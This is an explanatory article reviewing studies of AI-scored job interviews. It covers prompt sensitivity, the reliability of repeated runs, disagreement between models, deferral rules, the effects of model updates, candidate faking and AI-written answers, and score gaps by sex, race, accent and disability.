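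A developer also chooses the model, any sample answers to include, how many times to score each answer, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025), a study of clinical reasoning tests, points out that the same model can give different results under different settings. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, Stockdale, Hickman and Liu investigated how the model, the prompt and the design of the evaluation affect job interview scores, according to *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026).

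### The same model with five prompts

The clearest evidence of how much a prompt matters comes from university admissions. Healthcare courses often use "multiple mini-interviews", in which applicants respond to a series of short scenarios. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (Huynh, Guerin and Callwood, 2026) used 1,001 transcribed responses to four scenarios, such as consoling a grieving friend. Human experts had rated the responses from 1 to 7 on nine criteria, including soft skills such as empathy.

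The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Larger disagreements count for more, so a rating that is two points off costs four times as much as one that is one point off. These are some of the results for the grieving-friend scenario, all with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B:

| Prompt | Agreement with experts |
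|---|---|
| All nine criteria at once, no sample answers | 0.215 |
| The same, with three high-scoring samples | 0.280 |
| The same, with one low, one middling and one high sample | 0.363 |
| The same, with two low, one middling and one high sample | 0.329 |
| Cleaned transcript, a separate prompt for each criterion, three samples | 0.533 |

Without samples, the model tended to rate too generously. A balanced set of three gave it reference points along the scale, but a fourth sample made the ratings worse because they drifted towards the score of whichever sample came last. A vendor could therefore make its scores less accurate by adding one more good sample to its prompt.

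The best method used one prompt to remove filler words and repetition from the transcript, then nine more to score one criterion each. Huynh and colleagues suspected that scoring all the criteria together let them interfere with each other. That is plausible, but they changed several things at once, and their experiments with smaller models suggest that splitting the task doesn't always help. Separate scoring reduced agreement from 0.247 to 0.170 when they trained a small Llama model on the original transcripts, but raised it from 0.257 to 0.316 when they used cleaned transcripts.

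Separate prompts don't guarantee that the scores measure separate qualities. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, 117 people wrote answers to 12 questions aimed at four competencies, but the language model's scores correlated substantially with one another.

### Did prompting beat training?

Huynh and colleagues then used their best method with four newer models on all four scenarios. Average agreement with the experts was 0.621 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.618 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.466 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.432 for GPT-5. The best model they had trained themselves reached only 0.316.

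The result suggests that an organization with only a few hundred rated answers may do better by prompting a large model than by training a small one. It doesn't show that prompting beats the trained systems already on the market, because the trained models here were small and learned from about 800 responses, whereas HireVue used tens of thousands. The ranking of the four large models is less informative, since the researchers had developed the prompts on an earlier Llama model, which may have given Llama 4 an advantage.

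The paper describes the method's reliability as comparable to that of human experts, but the human comparison it reports comes from school essays, and scoring those is a different task from judging empathy in a spoken answer. On two sets of essays, Llama 4's agreement with human scores was 0.638 and 0.663, while agreement between two human raters was 0.620 and 0.530.

The size of the errors is another reason for caution. Llama 4's squared errors averaged 0.87, so its ratings were typically about a point away from the experts', a large gap when 85% of the experts' ratings were a 4, 5 or 6. Giving every applicant the experts' average rating would have produced a mean squared error of about 1.1, lower than Gemini's 1.28 or GPT-5's 1.25. Gemini's and GPT-5's ratings did help identify who had answered well, as their kappas show, but an employer could not safely apply a cut-off designed for human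 ratings to them.

### Averaging repeated runs

A language model can give the same transcript a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. One remedy is to score it several times and average the results. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses* (Rubin and Grissom, 2026) works out how many runs are needed, using answers from teachers and other staff in Tennessee who hoped to become school principals.

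The study included 188 short written answers, averaging 49 words, about choosing between two candidates for a teaching job. Another 124 answers, averaging 253 words, came from interviews about how to hire effective teachers. The researchers scored both sets with GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Amazon Nova Lite. They first ran each model 50 times on a portion of the answers and found that the average of about ten runs was close enough to the 50-run average. Averaging runs, like averaging raters, does not remove consistent bias.

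Adding sample answers to the prompt raised agreement with human scorers by an average of 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding step-by-step explanations of the samples' scores brought the gain to 0.10. The weakest models improved most, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained no more than 0.03. All the models agreed better with people on concrete questions, such as which candidate the writer preferred, than on how convincing the writer's reasoning was. Interview rubrics include many questions of the second kind.

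Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-4o often agreed with the average human score more closely than the human scorers agreed with one another. This comparison favours the software, as it did with the trained models. Rubin and Grissom conclude that a model could replace human scorers in their setting, but they note that they did not test whether the human scores were valid.

They also asked the models to rate their confidence in each score from 0 to 1. About nine in ten ratings were 0.6 or higher, so they were little help in finding doubtful scores. Variation between runs was more useful, and the researchers recommend that people check the answers on which a model's scores vary most.

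An employer that wants to check how well a model's scores agree with human ratings should rate more answers than Rubin and Grissom's results might suggest. They found that samples of 8% to 30% of the written answers gave nearly the same agreement as the full set, but that was the average over 50 random samples, and a single sample can be far off. If an employer rates 20 answers and finds a correlation of 0.7 with the model's scores, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.87.

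### Nine models, ten answers

*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of models. In March 2026, the researchers gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ten interview questions for software engineers, each with one answer from a popular online preparation guide. They told the models to act as an interviewer at Google, Meta or Amazon and choose one of five ratings from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire", but didn't describe what would earn each rating. They repeated the scoring 10 to 50 times and collected 4,600 ratings.

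More than three-quarters of the ratings were "Leaning Hire". "Strong Hire" made up 0.43%, and no model chose "No Hire". Zhu and colleagues call this scale collapse and calculate that the models used the five-point scale as if it had about two points. This would be a serious problem for an employer with 2,000 applicants, because most of them would be tied.

But the ten answers were all examples of what a candidate should say. A sensible human interviewer might also rate them all about the same and reject none. The study would have needed some terrible and some outstanding answers to show that the models can't use the whole scale. The experts in the mini-interview study also used a narrow part of their scale, after an initial screening had removed the weaker applicants.

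The similarity of the answers also complicates the results on reliability, which here means the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between answers and not from chance:

| Model | Reliability over repeated runs | Spread of average ratings across questions (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-pro | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
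| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

GPT-5.4 mini had low reliability even though it usually gave an item the same rating on every run. In its worst set of runs, it still did so for 60% of the items. It rated nearly everything "Leaning Hire", so the few ratings that differed made up much of the variation. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical ratings on every run for only 20% of items, but its reliability was higher because it distinguished more between the answers. A vendor could report whichever measure makes its product look better, so a buyer should ask for both the reliability and the percentage of items that got identical ratings on every run.

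These figures also come from rescoring the same text, so they leave out the differences between a candidate's first and second interviews, which reduced the reliability of the older systems.

### When two models disagree

Two models gave opposite verdicts on identical answers, which is the most useful result for employers. At the senior level, GPT-5.4-pro always rated the answers about tough feedback and about conflict with a teammate "Leaning No Hire", while GPT-5.4 mini always rated them "Leaning Hire". Rerunning either model would therefore not have revealed the disagreement. Without human ratings of these answers, there is no way to tell which model was right.

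Agreement across all nine models was 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Trained people can do worse, and at Amazon the reliability of a single rater was 0.21 to 0.29 on a related measure.

Zhu and colleagues were most surprised by how differently GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro ranked the ten items. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only ten items, both figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8 for the first and from about 0.5 to 0.97 for the second. The items were also answers to ten different questions, while candidates for the same job usually answer the same ones. The study therefore can't show how much switching models would change the ranking of candidates.

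For the same reason, it can't support the claim that identical answers receive ratings two grades apart depending on the question. Most models gave the "Tell me about yourself" answer a 2, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the answer about not knowing something a 4, but these were different answers, and one may have been better than the other.

### Letting the software decline to decide

The teamwork rubric above gives the lowest score, 1, both to a candidate who describes no teamwork and to one who describes harming her team. An employer that rejects everyone with a 1 treats failing to describe teamwork as evidence of being bad at it. Alsayed proposes that the software defer in such cases, so that the employer can ask another question or have a person review the answer.

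Under Alsayed's rules, a language model checks an answer against three criteria and labels the evidence for each as positive, negative or insufficient. It must support a positive or negative label with a quotation, and a separate program checks that the quoted words appear in the answer. One confirmed negative results in "do not advance", three confirmed positives result in "advance", and anything else results in deferral. The call-centre candidate, who never said what she did herself, would probably get a follow-up question instead of a rejection.

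The full version adds a stability test, in which the model scores three differently worded versions of the same answer and defers on all three if the results don't match. A real candidate gives only one version, so an employer would need software to reword the answer twice without changing its meaning.

Alsayed compared four methods on 216 test answers for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers. Disagreement means that a decision to advance or not differed from a reference judgment made mostly by AI:

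| Method | Decisions made | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, with a middle band deferred | 154 of 216 (71%) | 3 (1.9%) |
| Evidence labels | 200 (93%) | 9 (4.5%) |
| Evidence labels and checked quotations | 195 (90%) | 8 (4.1%) |
| All of these checks plus the stability test | 184 (85%) | 7 (3.8%) |

Compared with evidence labels alone, the full method made 16 fewer decisions and had two fewer disagreements, while the plain average score made 46 fewer decisions and had six fewer disagreements. Both made about eight fewer decisions for each disagreement avoided, so the full method's extra checks were no more efficient than an ordinary score with a wide middle band. The stability test deferred 11 decisions, ten of which had matched the reference.

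The quotation check caught few errors because the model rarely invented quotations. The check can't detect when a real quotation fails to support the label.

The test also didn't examine deferral very thoroughly. Alsayed had instructed the model to leave necessary information out of 72 answers, a third of the total, but deferral was the reference judgment in only 22 cases. In at least 50 of the 72, either the model had included enough information anyway or the AI judging the answers had inferred too much from them. The same family of models wrote the answers and made most of the reference judgments, so the same errors could affect both. Alsayed acknowledges this and doesn't claim that the method improves hiring.

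The case for allowing deferral doesn't depend on these numbers, since a short or ambiguous answer can leave a question open. But if the employer doesn't follow up on deferred interviews, those candidates have in effect been rejected.

### When the model changes after the study

A vendor that trains its own model decides when to change it, but one that rents a general-purpose model may have to follow another company's schedule. A product can keep its name and validation report while the model behind it changes. Zhu and colleagues warn that such updates can invalidate an evaluation without anyone noticing. They compared models that were available at the same time, so their data show that switching models can matter, but not how often an update invalidates an evaluation.

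The makers' most powerful models, for example, gave lower average ratings than their cheapest ones on all ten questions, by an average of 0.31 points. Suppose an upgrade lowers every candidate's score by half a standard deviation. The ranking and the correlation with job performance stay the same, so a validation study would detect no change. But a fixed cut-off that used to pass half of one group of applicants would now pass 31%. If a second group averages 0.2 standard deviations lower, its pass rate would fall from 42% to 24%. Its impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold, even though the employer itself changed nothing.

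Ranking applicants against one another avoids the problem only if the same model scores all of them. If the model changes halfway through a hiring campaign, people who applied in the second week will be scored more harshly than people who applied in the first.

Changing the prompt also counts as updating the scorer. In the mini-interview study, rewriting the instructions and cleaning the transcripts more than doubled one model's agreement with experts, with no change to the model itself. A validation report for a prompted scorer therefore needs to state the exact model version, the full prompt with its sample answers, the settings and the number of runs. Alsayed recorded the dated version of GPT-5.4 mini, so others can check whether they are testing the same version.

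An employer can ask the vendor to keep using a fixed version of the model and to give notice before replacing it. When the vendor re-scores old interviews to check an update, it should also count how many candidates would cross the cut-off in either direction.

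## Can candidates raise their scores without being better at the job?

A score can lose validity even if the software stays the same, because candidates can change how they answer. For example, if candidates hear that a product rewards a certain style of answer, they can adopt that style and score higher without being any better at the job.

An equal rise for everyone would leave the correlation with performance unchanged. The damage comes from some people gaining more than others. If the gains are unrelated to performance and to the original scores, the new correlation is

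r / √(1 + g²)

where r is the old correlation and g is the spread of the gains divided by the spread of the original scores. Take HireVue's correlation of 0.24, and suppose one candidate in five learns a trick worth one standard deviation. Then g is 0.4 and the correlation falls only to 0.22, a drop that most validation studies would miss. But if the top-scoring fifth of all candidates advance, 46% of those who know the trick get through, compared with 14% of everyone else.

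The correlations in HireVue's predictive studies already reflect any exaggeration by those applicants, but not the effect of habits that spread among applicants later. Amazon's participants already had their jobs, so they had little reason to exaggerate.

### Self-promotion and invention

Psychologists call people's attempts to influence how they come across **impression management**. Some of it is honest. If the call-centre candidate makes sure to mention that she once ran a shift alone, she gives the employer true and useful information, and her score probably should rise. It is deceptive if she invents the shift or tells a colleague's story as her own. Software that reads only a transcript can't check whether she really ran the shift.

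*Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior* points out that faking threatens validity only if it works. In its field study, the amount of faking people admitted to was not significantly related to their success in selection interviews.

People can fake questionnaires too, so it matters whether software-scored interviews are easier to fake than the alternatives. A 2025 paper by Hickman, Liff and colleagues, which Alsayed cites, compares how susceptible self-reports, human interview ratings and AI interview ratings are to faking. *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, by Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, gives a rough measure of how faking affects the validity of personality questionnaires. It compared people who answered honestly with applicants and people told to fake. Across 80 pairs of samples,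 the average difference in validity was at least 0.05 for every trait. A drop of 0.05 would lower HireVue's validity from 0.24 to 0.19.

### Do people exaggerate more for software?

*From Opacity to Transparency* (Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments on how candidates behave when they expect software to judge them. In the first, 466 people recorded answers to two questions for an imaginary management job, with a bonus for doing well. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups and told them that the evaluator would be a person, an AI, or an AI whose workings they explained. They told the third group that the AI would rate qualities such as teamwork and personality from facial expressions, sentiment and keywords, according to a University of Georgia news report, *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026).

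Afterwards, the participants rated statements such as "I told fictional stories to best present my credentials" on a seven-point scale. Those who faced the unexplained AI reported 0.45 points more fabrication and 0.45 points less honest self-promotion than those who expected a human evaluator. They also became more stressed. When the researchers explained the AI, none of these differences from the human-evaluator group remained significant.

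The researchers then repeated the test with real money at stake. They paid online workers $3 for a short piece of writing and invited them to apply, by recorded interview, for a second job paying $50 for two hours. There were 100 places, and 398 people took part. Again, those who faced the unexplained AI reported inventing more than those who expected a person, by 0.42 points.

The questionnaire answers suggest something milder than Lakhiwal's comment to Melancon that "a lot of embellishment was happening." In the second experiment, the average for invention was only 1.51 on a scale that starts at 1, so most people admitted to little or none. Some may have answered dishonestly, but the researchers had told participants in the first experiment that their questionnaire answers wouldn't affect their pay.

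By contrast, an earlier study of 144 pairs of participants, *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews*, found less deception in recorded interviews than in live ones, and less extensive fabrication when an AI helped with the assessment. It is therefore unclear whether AI scoring generally makes candidates more dishonest. How much they know about the scoring may matter more.

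### Could the software tell?

In the $50 experiment, Lakhiwal and colleagues also recruited 398 human evaluators, most of whom had interviewed candidates before. Each read one applicant's earlier writing sample and then watched that applicant's interview. The table sets their judgments beside the software's scores from the first experiment:

| Whom candidates expected to judge them | Embellishment noticed by human evaluators | Performance rated by human evaluators (standard deviations from average) | Software's score out of 100 |
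|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 2.92 | +0.17 | 56.8 |
| An unexplained AI | 3.55 | −0.23 | 61.4 |
| An explained AI | 3.05 | +0.01 | 56.8 |

The group that faced the unexplained AI got the highest scores from the software but the lowest performance ratings from the human evaluators. The 4.5-point gap in the software's scores is about a fifth of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant. A cut-off that passed half of the people who expected a human evaluator would pass about 59% of those who faced the unexplained AI.

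This doesn't show that the software rewarded lies, because it couldn't have detected an invented story. It used candidates' facial expressions to produce an "affinity" score, meant to capture traits such as trustworthiness and compassion. The group that exaggerated more was also more stressed, which may have changed their expressions. The provider reports correlations above 0.95 for its system, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 0.40 that Hickman and colleagues found for personality scores. Products that score transcripts could give quite different results, though they can't check a story against the facts either.

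The human evaluators could compare each interview with a sample of the person's earlier work, which recruiters often don't have. Even so, it is much easier to notice that one group embellished more on average than to identify which individuals did. The evaluators also coded each answer for signs of truthfulness, such as specific details and unexpected complications. Those codes correlated at only −0.13 with how much people admitted to inventing.

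In a further experiment, 932 people evaluated the interviews from the first experiment, and half of these evaluators saw the software's scores. Lakhiwal and colleagues found that those who did anchored on the scores and discounted their own judgment. An employer that relies on a recruiter to catch what the software misses should therefore have the recruiter rate each answer before seeing its score.

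### Acting more analytical

Candidates can also change their scores without saying anything false. In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse (2025) warn that people who expect an AI to assess them emphasize their analytical side and play down their empathy, creativity and intuition.

PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants first gave an honest account of themselves and completed a simulated application days later. Those who expected a machine to evaluate them presented themselves very differently from before. When the researchers simulated a strict cut-off for logical thinking, more than a quarter of those who passed under machine assessment would have failed under human assessment.

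That figure comes from a simulation, not from hiring decisions. But if a hospital's software scores nurses for compassion, and candidates hide their compassion because they think a computer will give higher scores for logic, their scores will understate it. People who guess correctly what the software measures will have an advantage over equally compassionate people who don't.

### When tailored writing became cheap

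Candidates who type their answers can now have a language model write them. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how this affected written applications on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a short proposal and a price. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

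The economists used a language model to rate how well each proposal was tailored to the job, for example whether the writer had clearly read the posting and understood its goal. In a small check, the model's ratings were at least as close to a person's as two people's ratings were to each other. The economists measured effort as the time between a freelancer's first click on the job and when they submitted the proposal.

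Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, for jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because tailored proposals took more effort and freelancers who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job. This fits the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, in which a demanding action reveals ability because able people find it easier.

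After ChatGPT's release, the extra amount employers would pay to hire someone whose proposal was tailored to the job fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person hired would complete the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to have taken less effort. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

Galdin and Silbert also used a mathematical model of the pre-ChatGPT freelance market to simulate what would happen if written proposals revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Abler freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they were hired less often when employers had little information besides price. The simulated case is extreme, and Galdin and Silbert did not observe these effects in the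 actual market.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of the same platform, also concludes that AI made cover letters less informative, but it finds no evidence that overall matching rates or wages changed. The matching result fits the simulation, because employers can fill as many jobs as before with different people. The wage result fits less well, since average wages fall by 5% in the simulation.

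Much of the value of a freelancer's proposal came from the effort it took, whereas an interview answer is supposed to be informative because of what it says. But typed answers can also become less informative if the candidate's software supplies the content. The study of written answers by Campion and colleagues dates from 2016, when applicants couldn't get a polished account from a chatbot in seconds. An employer that scores typed answers today needs evidence from people who had access to a chatbot.

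### Machine-written interview answers

HireVue (2024) tested ChatGPT on HireVue's own AI-scored interview questions, and *Do Cheaters Prosper?* (HireVue, 2025) reports the same results. When given only the question, ChatGPT scored about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is the average for candidates. With better instructions it could score 5, but the vast majority of its answers scored lower.

An average answer would still add a full point for a candidate who would otherwise score 2, though it would not help a strong candidate. Average answers to every question would usually lift someone out of HireVue's red band, the bottom third of applicants. The results date from June 2024 or earlier, and language models have improved greatly since then, so newer models may raise scores further.

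HireVue's test can't show whether language models that score answers give higher scores to machine-written text than to equally good human writing, because it compared ChatGPT's answers with those of an average candidate, and the two could differ in content as well as style. A better test would use a language model to reword real candidates' answers without adding or removing facts, then compare the scores of the two versions. If the reworded answers scored higher, the scorer would be rewarding style. The campaign group Privacy International has looked at AI-written CVs, which raise the same concern.

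Scoring written answers on style would be a similar error to that of Retorio's software, which rated a candidate as more conscientious when a bookshelf was visible. It could be harder to notice, because a well-written sentence looks like a legitimate reason for a high score.

### Are human interviewers any harder to impress?

Defenders of the software can fairly reply that human interviewers fall for self-presentation too. In the study of 144 pairs, people were poor at detecting deception, and Lakhiwal's evaluators did better only when judging whole groups with the help of writing samples. An employer that replaces software with an unaided recruiter shouldn't expect the recruiter to catch most invented stories.

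A weakness in widely used scoring software can affect more hiring decisions than a weakness in one recruiter's judgment. A candidate who learns what raises her score on a product that hundreds of employers use may gain an advantage with all of them, and so may anyone she tells.

Live follow-up questions are a plausible remedy, since invented stories are harder to sustain when someone asks for details, but the evidence is mixed. In *Opportunities and challenges of asynchronous video interviews*, recruiters in Türkiye describe candidates who communicated well on video but were less impressive face to face, and worry about rehearsed answers and the misuse of generative AI. These are impressions, and candidates may also perform worse in person because they are nervous. The study of 144 pairs found more deception in live interviews than in recorded ones.

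Some employers might welcome a polished AI-written answer, because using AI well is part of many jobs. Alsayed makes the related point that clear communication can itself be a job requirement. But the Freelancer.com results are evidence against assuming that such an answer shows a useful skill. Skill with AI should help with coding, yet after ChatGPT's release, a more tailored proposal no longer predicted that a freelancer would finish the job. Pressing a button to generate a proposal takes little skill, however, so a harder test of AI use might still predict performance. To measure that skill, an employer could give every candidate the same AI tool and a realistic task, then compare the scores with how well the people it hires do the work.

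## Do some groups of candidates score lower, and why?

Some of the largest published gaps in automated scores are between people raised in English-speaking countries and people raised elsewhere. Gaps between men and women tend to be smaller and often favour women. A gap can come from prejudice, a technical fault or a real difference in the skill being assessed, so a gap alone doesn't show that the software is unfair.

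### How big are the gaps?

Researchers usually report a gap as a standardised difference, or **Cohen's d**, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If women average 3.4, men average 3.2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, d is 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow bell curves and half of the higher-scoring group passes, 42% of the other group passes at a d of 0.2, 31% at 0.5 and 21% at 0.8.

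Two studies compared software with people who had scored the same answers. A plus sign means that the first group scored higher:

| Study | Comparison | d, human scores | d, software scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (Amazon) | Women and men | +0.37 | +0.36 |
| | Black and White | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| | Hispanic and White | +0.24 | +0.16 |
| | Asian and White | −0.43 | −0.50 |
| Avery and colleagues | Women and men | −0.11 | +0.25 |
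| | Underrepresented minorities (mainly Black and Hispanic) and others | −0.14 | +0.19 |

Amazon's figure for Black participants is based on only 29 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.42, so the true gap could be substantial in either direction.

HireVue's gaps are smaller. Across the company's fifteen competencies, Liff and colleagues report values of d between −0.14 and 0.06 for sex, race and age. At the employers where they also measured job performance, the range was −0.20 to 0.10. Small gaps are expected because HireVue had trained these models with a penalty for group differences.

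The company didn't have most applicants' own answers about their sex and race, so it used software to guess them from still images. In an earlier study, that software identified race correctly 87% of the time. Wrong guesses mix the groups together and make gaps look smaller. If the software misplaced 13% of each of two equally large groups, a true gap of 0.20 would appear as about 0.15. Pooling applicants for many jobs can also hide gaps within single jobs, as Fortune (2026) reports for pymetrics, a vendor of hiring games.

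### What could cause a gap?

Suppose the call-centre candidate belongs to a group that averages half a standard deviation below everyone else on "teamwork". Each possible cause calls for a different test:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The human raters marked the group down, and the software learned to do the same | Raters score the same words higher when they can't tell who is speaking |
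| The software uses features that reveal group membership | The gap is wider in the software's scores than in the ratings it learned from |
| Speech recognition makes more mistakes with the group's voices | The gap shrinks when the software scores transcripts typed by people |
| The group really is weaker at the skill, on average | A separate, unbiased measure of the skill shows the same gap |

A gap in scores between groups can have several causes at once. At Amazon, most of the gap between Asian and White participants was already present in the human ratings. About 61% of the Asian participants had spent most of their lives outside English-speaking countries. This group scored 0.56 standard deviations lower than White participants when rated by humans and 0.68 lower when scored by the software. For Asian participants from English-speaking countries, the gap was 0.20 with both.

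Language or culture therefore explains part of the gap, but it's unclear whether the raters were unfair. They listened to recordings, so an accent could have influenced them. *To Trust, or Not to Trust?* (2019), an earlier study of automated video interviews, found that demographic characteristics had a noticeable effect on models of human ratings, despite having little to do with the relevant behaviour. But some participants may also have found it harder to explain themselves in English, which could matter in a job that involves a lot of talking.

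Job performance could help settle the question. If the scores underrated Asian employees, those employees should do better at work than White colleagues with the same score. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference for any group. However, their analysis had only a 41% chance of detecting a small effect for Asian participants, and about 15% for the other minorities. They also measured performance by managers' ratings, and managers can share the raters' prejudices.

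### Voices and faces reveal a person's sex

The clearest evidence that software can itself add a gap comes from Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*. They collected mock interviews from 733 people, mostly students, and asked trained assistants to rate how hireable each person seemed. They then selected 262 men and 262 women with nearly identical average ratings. An employer picking the top tenth by human rating would have selected men and women at equal rates.

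The researchers trained separate models on people's words, their voices, and their faces and movements, and a fourth on everything together. They ran each model 100 times with different divisions of the data, with these average results:

| What the model used | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation for women minus correlation for men | Impact ratio, top 10% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
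| Voice | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Face and movement | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| All three | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Adding voices and faces to words barely improved accuracy, but it widened the difference in accuracy between the sexes and lowered the impact ratio. The result for faces is the most convincing. Its ratio of 0.52 means that the top tenth, only about 52 people, contained roughly 18 of one sex and 34 of the other, which would rarely happen by chance. The drop in the ratio from 0.87 to 0.76 could easily be chance, since it amounts to replacing about two people of one sex with two of the other.

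The same features can also reveal a person's sex. Booth and colleagues trained models that could tell which of two people was the woman 99% of the time from their voices, 79% from their faces and movements, and 73% from their words. Scoring only the transcript therefore does not fully hide a candidate's sex.

Koutsoumpis and colleagues report in *Beyond traditional interviews* that their models, which used words, voices and facial expressions, often amplified gender differences in favour of women. This can happen without any extra prejudice in the software. A model's predictions vary less than the ratings it learns from, because it can't reproduce the unpredictable part of each rating. If the predictions preserve the full difference between men and women, that difference is larger relative to their spread. A standardised gap of d in the ratings becomes about d/R in the predictions, where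 R is the model's correlation with the ratings. Their model of interview performance explained 44% of the variation, so R was about 0.66, and a gap of 0.20 in the ratings could become 0.30 in the scores.

### Does speech recognition lower the scores of people with accents?

Speech-recognition software makes more mistakes with some accents. At Amazon, the word error rate (roughly, the share of words the software gets wrong) was 11% for American accents, 18% for Indian accents and 21% for Chinese accents. In a 100-word answer, the software would get about ten more words wrong for a speaker with a Chinese accent than for one with an American accent. The error rate for Chinese accents is nearly twice the rate for American accents, though Liu and colleagues call these differences small.

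Stanford News (2020) describes a test of five speech-recognition systems on thousands of short speech samples. The systems got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of samples from Black speakers, compared with fewer than 2% from White speakers. Speech recognition has improved since then, and Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Amazon and Google have started projects to collect more varied speech.

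More transcription errors don't necessarily mean lower scores. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, tested this with two sets of mock interviews, from 1,014 and 414 people. They transcribed every interview five times, once by hand and four times with software, and trained scoring models on each version. The commercial services made significantly more errors for some groups in nearly all comparisons by sex, race and whether English was a second language, but the errors did not meaningfully bias the scores.

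This is the best evidence on the question, and it suggests that speech recognition isn't the main cause of gaps between large groups. A scoring model uses hundreds of words, so a few dozen mistakes probably don't change the score much. But a group's average score can look normal even if the software transcribes a few members' answers very badly. Any comparison of scores would also leave out candidates whose interviews go unscored because of a strong accent, as can happen at HireVue.

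### Language models and Indian interviews

Language style can affect a score even when the transcript is accurate. For *Invisible Filters* (2025), Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues had job seekers in India and the UK record answers to five general interview questions. They removed names, cities and other identifying details from the transcripts, then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two general-purpose language models from 2024, to rate each candidate as a recruiter would. They analysed 99 Indian and 95 British interviews.

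Both models rated the British candidates as more hireable. In a random pairing of an Indian and a British transcript, GPT-4o rated the British one higher about 76% of the time and Gemini about 80%. If the scores were normally distributed, 76% would correspond to a gap of about 1.0 standard deviations (d), twice Amazon's gap between Asian and White participants.

The researchers then tried to explain the gap with features of the language, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and hedging words like "maybe". After they took these into account, British candidates still scored 0.44 points higher for hireability on a five-point scale, and 0.83 points higher for storytelling. Transcription errors probably weren't the main cause, because in the 30% of transcripts checked manually, most errors affected names, which the researchers removed.

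Rao and colleagues also tested whether names alone would change the scores. They took 50 of the Indian transcripts and gave each one eight different names, which varied by gender, region (northern or southern India) and caste (higher or lower). GPT-4o's scores did not change significantly with region or caste, and the small effects of gender disappeared in a follow-up test. An employer that checked the software only by swapping these names would therefore have missed the large gap between the two countries.

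That gap may not be bias, though. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British group were 30 or older. Older people have more work experience to describe, and some of the questions asked about it. All the British participants also spoke English as their first language. Nobody rated the interviews by hand, so we can't tell whether human recruiters would have seen the same difference. A better test would match candidates on age and experience, and have recruiters from both countries rate the same transcripts.

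### Disability

Comparing selection rates works badly for disability because the groups are small. Suppose half of all applicants pass, but only two of the six deaf applicants do. The impact ratio is 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold. But even if each deaf applicant had a 50% chance of passing, two or fewer of the six would pass about a third of the time.

Grouping all disabled applicants together gives a larger sample but can hide a low pass rate among people with a particular disability. Suppose 100 disabled applicants include ten whose disability affects their speech. If one of those ten passes and 45 of the other 90 do, the overall pass rate is 46%. If 50% of non-disabled applicants pass, the impact ratio is a reassuring 0.92, even though the software rejected nine of the ten people whose speech it may have failed to understand.

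The accent studies compare people by accent, race and sex, so they don't fill this gap. A deaf speaker's pronunciation may differ from anything in the software's training data, and software may transcribe a stammer as repeated or invented words. A vendor could check by recording deaf people and people who stammer, then comparing the scores from automatic transcripts with those from careful human ones. Even a few dozen recordings could reveal a serious fault, because the two scores being compared belong to the same person.

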